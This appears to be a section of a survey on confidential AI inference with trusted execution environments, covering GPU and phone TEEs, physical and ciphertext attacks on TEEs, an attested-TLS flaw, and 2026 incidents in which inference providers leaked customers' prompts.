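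*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses similar random checks for training that adds noise to protect the people in the training data. The GPU must commit to its result before the TEE reveals the random seed for the noise, so the host cannot adjust the result to cancel the noise. The TEE updates the model immediately and checks the selected steps later, so the GPU does not have to wait.

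## Running the whole model in a TEE, and attacks on the TEE itself

Masks, disguised weights and hidden tests are needed because the GPU sits outside the TEE. Cloud operators can now buy GPUs that can be part of the TEE, so the whole network runs inside it and the host never receives an unencrypted value. This removes the leaks at the cut between the TEE and the GPU, but security then depends entirely on an assumption nearly all the designs share, that nobody can get into the TEE.

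### A request to a protected cloud service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways of getting secrets into a protected accelerator, such as a GPU. In one, only the accelerator can decrypt them, and the main processor passes on data it cannot read. In the other, a program in a TEE on the main processor decrypts them and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work in the second way. A request to such a service takes six steps:

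1. Before any customer connects, a key service checks the attestation evidence and releases the key that decrypts the weights inside the TEE.
2. The customer's software checks the machine's attestation report and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.
3. A gateway, such as a reseller, may pass the encrypted prompt on. It can read only what travels outside the encryption.
4. Inside the confidential virtual machine, a small program called a proxy decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model server, the software that runs the model.
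5. The model server sends the data to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU runs every layer and returns the reply over the same link.
6. The proxy encrypts the reply with a key that the customer supplied and sends it back.

The operator still sees when messages arrive and how long they are, but it doesn't see the hidden states that an attack such as TokenInfer would decode. The TEE also no longer needs Freivalds' check, because the attested software runs the linear layers too. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call this computational integrity, meaning assurance that a machine ran the claimed program, which doesn't protect against flaws in the program itself.

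The slowdown is small, only 1–3% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. An earlier benchmark by Zhu, Yin and colleagues, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), tested language models with 8, 14 and 70 billion weights. The slowdown was below 7% for most queries and close to zero for the largest model and for long inputs. Most of the extra time went into moving encrypted data between the main processor and the GPU. A larger model does more arithmetic for each byte transferred, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the total time. Yin has an interest in the result, having co-founded Phala, which sells TEE-based inference, but these figures are so far below SpliTEE's 8.4-fold slowdown that this matters little.

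Protecting the GPU does not isolate customers from one another. A model server stores intermediate results for every earlier token of a conversation in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, put this cache at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents and conversations. Providers can reduce computation by reusing parts of the cache across customers, but Noor and colleagues warn that this sharing can leak one customer's prompt to another. For example, an unusually fast answer may reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker here is an ordinary customer, whose requests the TEE accepts as legitimate.

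### Who still has to trust whom

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party in such a deployment relies on the others for:

| Party | What the others trust it to do | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved program and the conditions for releasing the model key | Access to the customer's systems, stored data and operating logs |
| Data owner | Decide which data enter the service and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
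| Platform operator | Launch the machine correctly and keep it running | Unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Implement the protection and the measurements correctly, and fix flaws | Model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | Handle prompts, permissions and logs as the data owner's policy requires | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
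| Key-release authority | Check the evidence and apply the release policy | Control of the host or the virtual machine, by default |

The table has no row for the chip maker, although all six parties depend on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover this dependence by requiring the service provider to guarantee that nobody has stolen the hardware's secret signing key, since anyone who has it can forge attestation reports.

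NVIDIA says the design stops a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory and a thief from copying unencrypted weights off a disk. It does not protect against vulnerable inference software, an application that logs prompts, a corrupt administrator of the key service, side channels, physical attacks, or a malicious guest image (the software package that the virtual machine starts from).

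That last exception is important to the user because the model provider controls what goes into the image. A user who wants to hide prompts from the model provider as well as the cloud operator has to know what the image does with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties inspect the source code. NVIDIA argues that the parties can usually agree on signed and measured software without unrestricted access to each other's code, but that sensitive deployments may need a source review, especially where the code handles customers' data. Code that serves a language model always handles such data, so NVIDIA's exception usually applies when the goal is input privacy.

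The model owner is in a better position because it chooses the image and can refuse to release the key to any other image. It mainly has to trust the chip maker, the key service and its own software. The operator has the fewest secrets to protect, but it has to run a program whose memory it cannot inspect, and its promise to customers depends on the security of the hardware.

Encryption also leaves the operator some control over a customer's virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that staff who cannot log in to the machine may still be able to shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings through the cloud's administration tools. A provider can restrict these tools too, but outsiders find it hard to confirm that it has, so Amazon had a third party examine the restrictions in its Nitro system.

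### Whole models on phones

Consumer graphics cards have no confidential mode, and a phone's accelerator is usually run by the ordinary operating system, which the owner may control. Two recent systems bring the phone's accelerator into the TEE.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids moving accelerator drivers into TrustZone's secure world. These drivers are large, often closed-source, and written for the ordinary operating system, so moving them requires modifying them and adds a lot of code that everyone must trust. ASGARD instead uses a hypervisor to create a protected virtual machine with direct control of the accelerator, where the existing driver can run unmodified.

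Moon and colleagues then strip the protected software down to what the model needs. They also plan the computation so that it leaves the TEE less often, since each exit takes time. They built the system on an Android board with a Rockchip RK3588S processor and its built-in neural accelerator, without changing any of Rockchip's or Arm's closed software. They measured almost no added delay.

The memory that language models need is a second problem. Noor and colleagues note that a model has to read its entire set of weights for every token it generates. At one byte per weight, a model with four billion weights takes up 4 GB. A phone that permanently reserved this much memory for the TEE would have little left for other apps. If it released the memory after each conversation, the user would have to wait at the start of the next one while the TEE reclaimed the memory, loaded the weights from storage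 and decrypted them.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, EuroSys 2026), a TrustZone design, hides most of this wait. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the TEE can load and decrypt later layers while the accelerator works on earlier ones. The design also splits the accelerator's driver between the ordinary operating system, which keeps the large part that manages the device, and the TEE, which gets a small part that handles the protected work. The accelerator can then switch between protected and ordinary jobs without a full restart.

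On a Rockchip board, these changes cut the time to the first token by up to 90.9% and raised the generation speed of later tokens by up to 23.2%, compared with a simpler TrustZone system that lacks both. These figures don't measure how much slower a protected model is than an unprotected one.

Both designs avoid the trade-offs of partitioning the model. The device's owner sees no exposed layers to copy and no disguised columns to match against a public model, so ArrowRevelio and Collapse don't apply. The company also doesn't need the public backbone that TEESlice requires. As with any TEE, the owner can still train a substitute on the model's outputs.

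However, these two designs mainly keep out hostile software. TrustZone and hypervisors control which programs can access which parts of memory but, unlike SGX, do not by themselves encrypt the data in memory. An attacker who read a phone's memory chips directly might therefore find the weights unencrypted. Phone makers often stack the memory on top of the processor, which makes this difficult, but the TEE itself does not prevent it.

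### Physical access in a data centre and at home

Both adversaries can physically access the hardware, but under very different conditions. A dishonest technician in a large data centre works among colleagues and cameras, has limited time, and may not know which of thousands of machines will handle a particular customer's request. A device's owner can work unobserved and without a deadline, and can buy another device of the same type if the first breaks.

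This comparison assumes that the cloud attacker is an employee acting alone. If the company itself is dishonest, it is as free to attack the TEE as the device's owner is. A small provider could install a few servers in a rented room and spend as long as it liked on the attack.

Researchers published three attacks in 2025 that rely on physical access to a server's memory. In each one, the attacker places a device between the processor and a memory module to access the encrypted traffic between them.

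| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of secret keys, including attestation keys |

All three exploit a tradeoff in how these processors encrypt memory. To protect large amounts of memory at full speed, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value, and does not check whether the memory has returned an old value. An observer can therefore learn from repeated encrypted values without breaking the cipher.

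The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and WireTap and TEE.fail report setups that cost under $1,000. These attacks require skill and an opened server, but the equipment is far cheaper than the electron microscope in the Confidential Computing Consortium's list of exclusions.

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing one machine's data. Someone with the key can sign a report for a TEE that does not exist, and a customer who checks the signature will send secrets to an ordinary computer. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because customers rely on the main processor's attestation to know that the GPU belongs to a protected machine.

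Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks, which is consistent with their earlier documents. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes these attacks. A customer of a large, well-guarded cloud may find this exclusion acceptable. It is a bigger problem for a company that wants to place a valuable model on its customers' own servers, where the customers normally have physical access.

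Excluding physical attacks also leaves a gap for the most sensitive models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that defines five security levels. The top two, meant to withstand the most capable state-backed thieves, require TEEs with protection against physical attacks. A TEE whose maker excludes these attacks needs guards, locked racks or other hardware to meet that requirement.

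### Weights from encrypted memory

Some attacks need no physical access. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) targets the weights of a network that runs entirely inside a TEE. On the TEEs it covers, host software cannot decrypt protected memory but can see the ciphertext. As the network runs, the pattern of changes and repetitions in the ciphertext depends partly on the network's weights. Yuan and colleagues trained a second neural network to turn these patterns into weights that perform the same task as the hidden ones.

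This result matters for both threat models because the observer only has to control the host. A cloud operator that wants a customer's private model could use this approach instead of breaking the encryption. On a user's device, even full shielding, which Zhang and colleagues used as the standard for judging every partition, can leak more than the model's answers reveal.

AMD's newer server processors can prevent this attack by hiding the encrypted contents of memory from the host's software. Memory traffic is still visible outside the processor, though, so TEE.fail worked on machines with this protection.

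### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation proves that a particular program runs on a genuine chip, but not where that chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypting internet connections. Sardar's team found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for one server to a compromised machine without the client detecting it.

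The usual safeguard is to tie the attestation report to the encrypted connection. None of the seven methods tested for doing this stopped the diversion, in which the client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a malicious one.

SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group is adding formal verification, meaning mathematical proofs about a protocol, to the standards it is writing.

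The finding makes the memory attacks more serious. If customers cannot tell one genuine machine from another, compromising a single machine of the right type in private might be enough, without breaking into the data centre that serves them, provided the attacker can also redirect their traffic. A provider could reduce this risk by publishing a list of its own machines and having the client accept no others. The client would then have to trust the provider's list as well as the hardware.

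### Evidence that providers leaked prompts

In November 2026, the security company Dragos published evidence that prompts leak, which suggests that the cloud-server threat model is not overly cautious, even though most providers have a commercial reason to keep their customers' data safe. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports on about two million prompts that Dragos sent to AI services with traps inside them.

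According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), each prompt contained a web link and a fake key for an empty Amazon cloud account, and neither appeared anywhere else. If anyone opened the link or tried the key, Dragos knew that someone had read that prompt. The prompts went out between July and November, and intruders had taken data from three inference providers, the companies that run models for others. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the three knew about it until Dragos told them.

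The largest case involved a couple of hundred keys, each sent in a single request to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief obtained every request from those periods and tested some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which indicates that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. End-to-end encryption to a TEE would have made the traffic unreadable at that point.

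Some of the stolen requests had a "zero data retention" setting, a provider's promise not to store prompts after processing them. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." This promise binds the provider but does not technically prevent anyone from reading the data, which a TEE is meant to do.

The traps show that somebody read the planted prompts. Dragos concludes that the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled both together. That inference is reasonable, but the experiment produced no direct evidence of such copying.

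Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, some sellers switched on request logging and kept what customers sent. The Hacker News says these sellers appear to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller tried passwords taken from two prompts. Another company's routing service had quietly passed some of its traffic to this marketplace, so a customer's prompts could reach such a seller without the customer choosing it. The company has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

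Dragos also found that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent to American companies that resell the same models triggered the same visits. In one case, somebody posted a prompt's secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes.

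According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, the Chinese company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and automatically visited some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It also said that, in the requests it checked, it found no disclosure of prompts or replies to outsiders beyond the visits. This resembles part of what Dragos described, but Dragos did not identify its laboratory, so the connection is only a suspicion. Automatic visits also would not explain why a link appeared in a workplace chat weeks later.

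Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together AI, an inference provider, had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. An AI coding agent then accidentally put a password for the private collection into a public code repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples. They came mainly from four days in June and July and contained five of the researchers' fake credentials. A TEE would not have prevented this if the attested program had been allowed to save the samples, which is why NVIDIA lists logging by the application among the remaining dangers.

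### The dispute over TEE-based providers

Many of these requests passed through OpenRouter, a gateway that distributes customers' requests among inference providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (access points for particular models). Some of the endpoints lost that status only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

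OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller (2026), citing a post on X, says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter's announcement links to an incident report by Phala, but also to statements by Novita and Together, so a link doesn't prove that a provider was removed. Miller adds that OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November and none afterwards. This is consistent with Phala's removal but doesn't confirm the reason for it.

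If the names are right, one of the three removed providers was Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. That looks bad for TEEs, because such providers together handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic. But three cases are far too few to estimate how often TEE-based providers fail, and a company that advertises privacy may also attract more scrutiny.

Miller defends the technology by arguing that the TEE was not being used properly and that nobody defeated the hardware. The breached server at Phala was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the intruder also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in such a mode.

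The distinction is fair for the hardware, but it does little to help customers. A customer can detect a bypassed TEE only by checking the attestation report and encrypting the prompt directly to the TEE, and the usual route through an aggregator does not provide this. According to the anoni.net article, Dragos found that requests often pass through several intermediaries, each of which can see the complete prompt and reply. A customer who reaches a TEE-based provider this way has to trust everyone along the route.

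In a second case, the failure occurred inside a working TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that the company used to run its models. The intruder could run code on one inference server and could have seen the requests that server was processing on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The company confirmed that account details for about 100 users were stolen, along with data from 18 AI agents that ran outside its TEEs. It established that the intruder had access to the confidential requests, but not that anyone read them.

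NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing keeps out the host and the operator but does not make up for flaws in the protected program. Attestation could not have detected the problem either, because the server was running the published software, which contained the flaw. The company has fixed the flaw on all its servers and now applies the same security analysis to its inference software as to the enclave.

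According to Miller, the break-in was possible because NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions and an error in its own proxy let an outside request reach them. Outside reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had noticed the missing password in August and recorded in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to those functions. They missed the error in the proxy and the function that let the intruder run code. Public source code thus gave outsiders a real chance to find the problem.

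A third weakness concerns Venice, a reseller of protected inference. A researcher known as KTibow reported that the key for encrypting the model's reply travels outside the encrypted request, and that Venice's own server rewrites it. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could substitute another key and read the replies. Miller does not report that anyone has done this. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the weakness.

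The weak points in these three cases were a bypass mode, an administrative function without a password and a key in the wrong part of a message, and they had little to do with cryptography or chips. Miller says the software beneath NEAR AI's and Phala's services has had one professional audit, in 2025, and knows of no bug bounty programme that covers any of these providers.

### Private inference at the large laboratories

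The largest AI companies are moving in the same direction. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it is testing private inference, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had published white papers on the subject. Meta already uses its Private Processing system for WhatsApp. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar service built on its own AI chips. Smaller providers also reach many people through other companies' products. For example, NEAR AI now runs models for Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser.

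A laboratory that serves its own model has several of the roles in NVIDIA's table. It is the model provider and often the application developer, and it may write both the program inside the TEE and the app that checks the attestation report. A dishonest laboratory could ship an app that accepts any report. Its users therefore need outsiders who can examine both programs and match the attested code to published source code. Miller's proposal includes public logs of the attestation reports, so that auditors can later find out what ran on a particular day.
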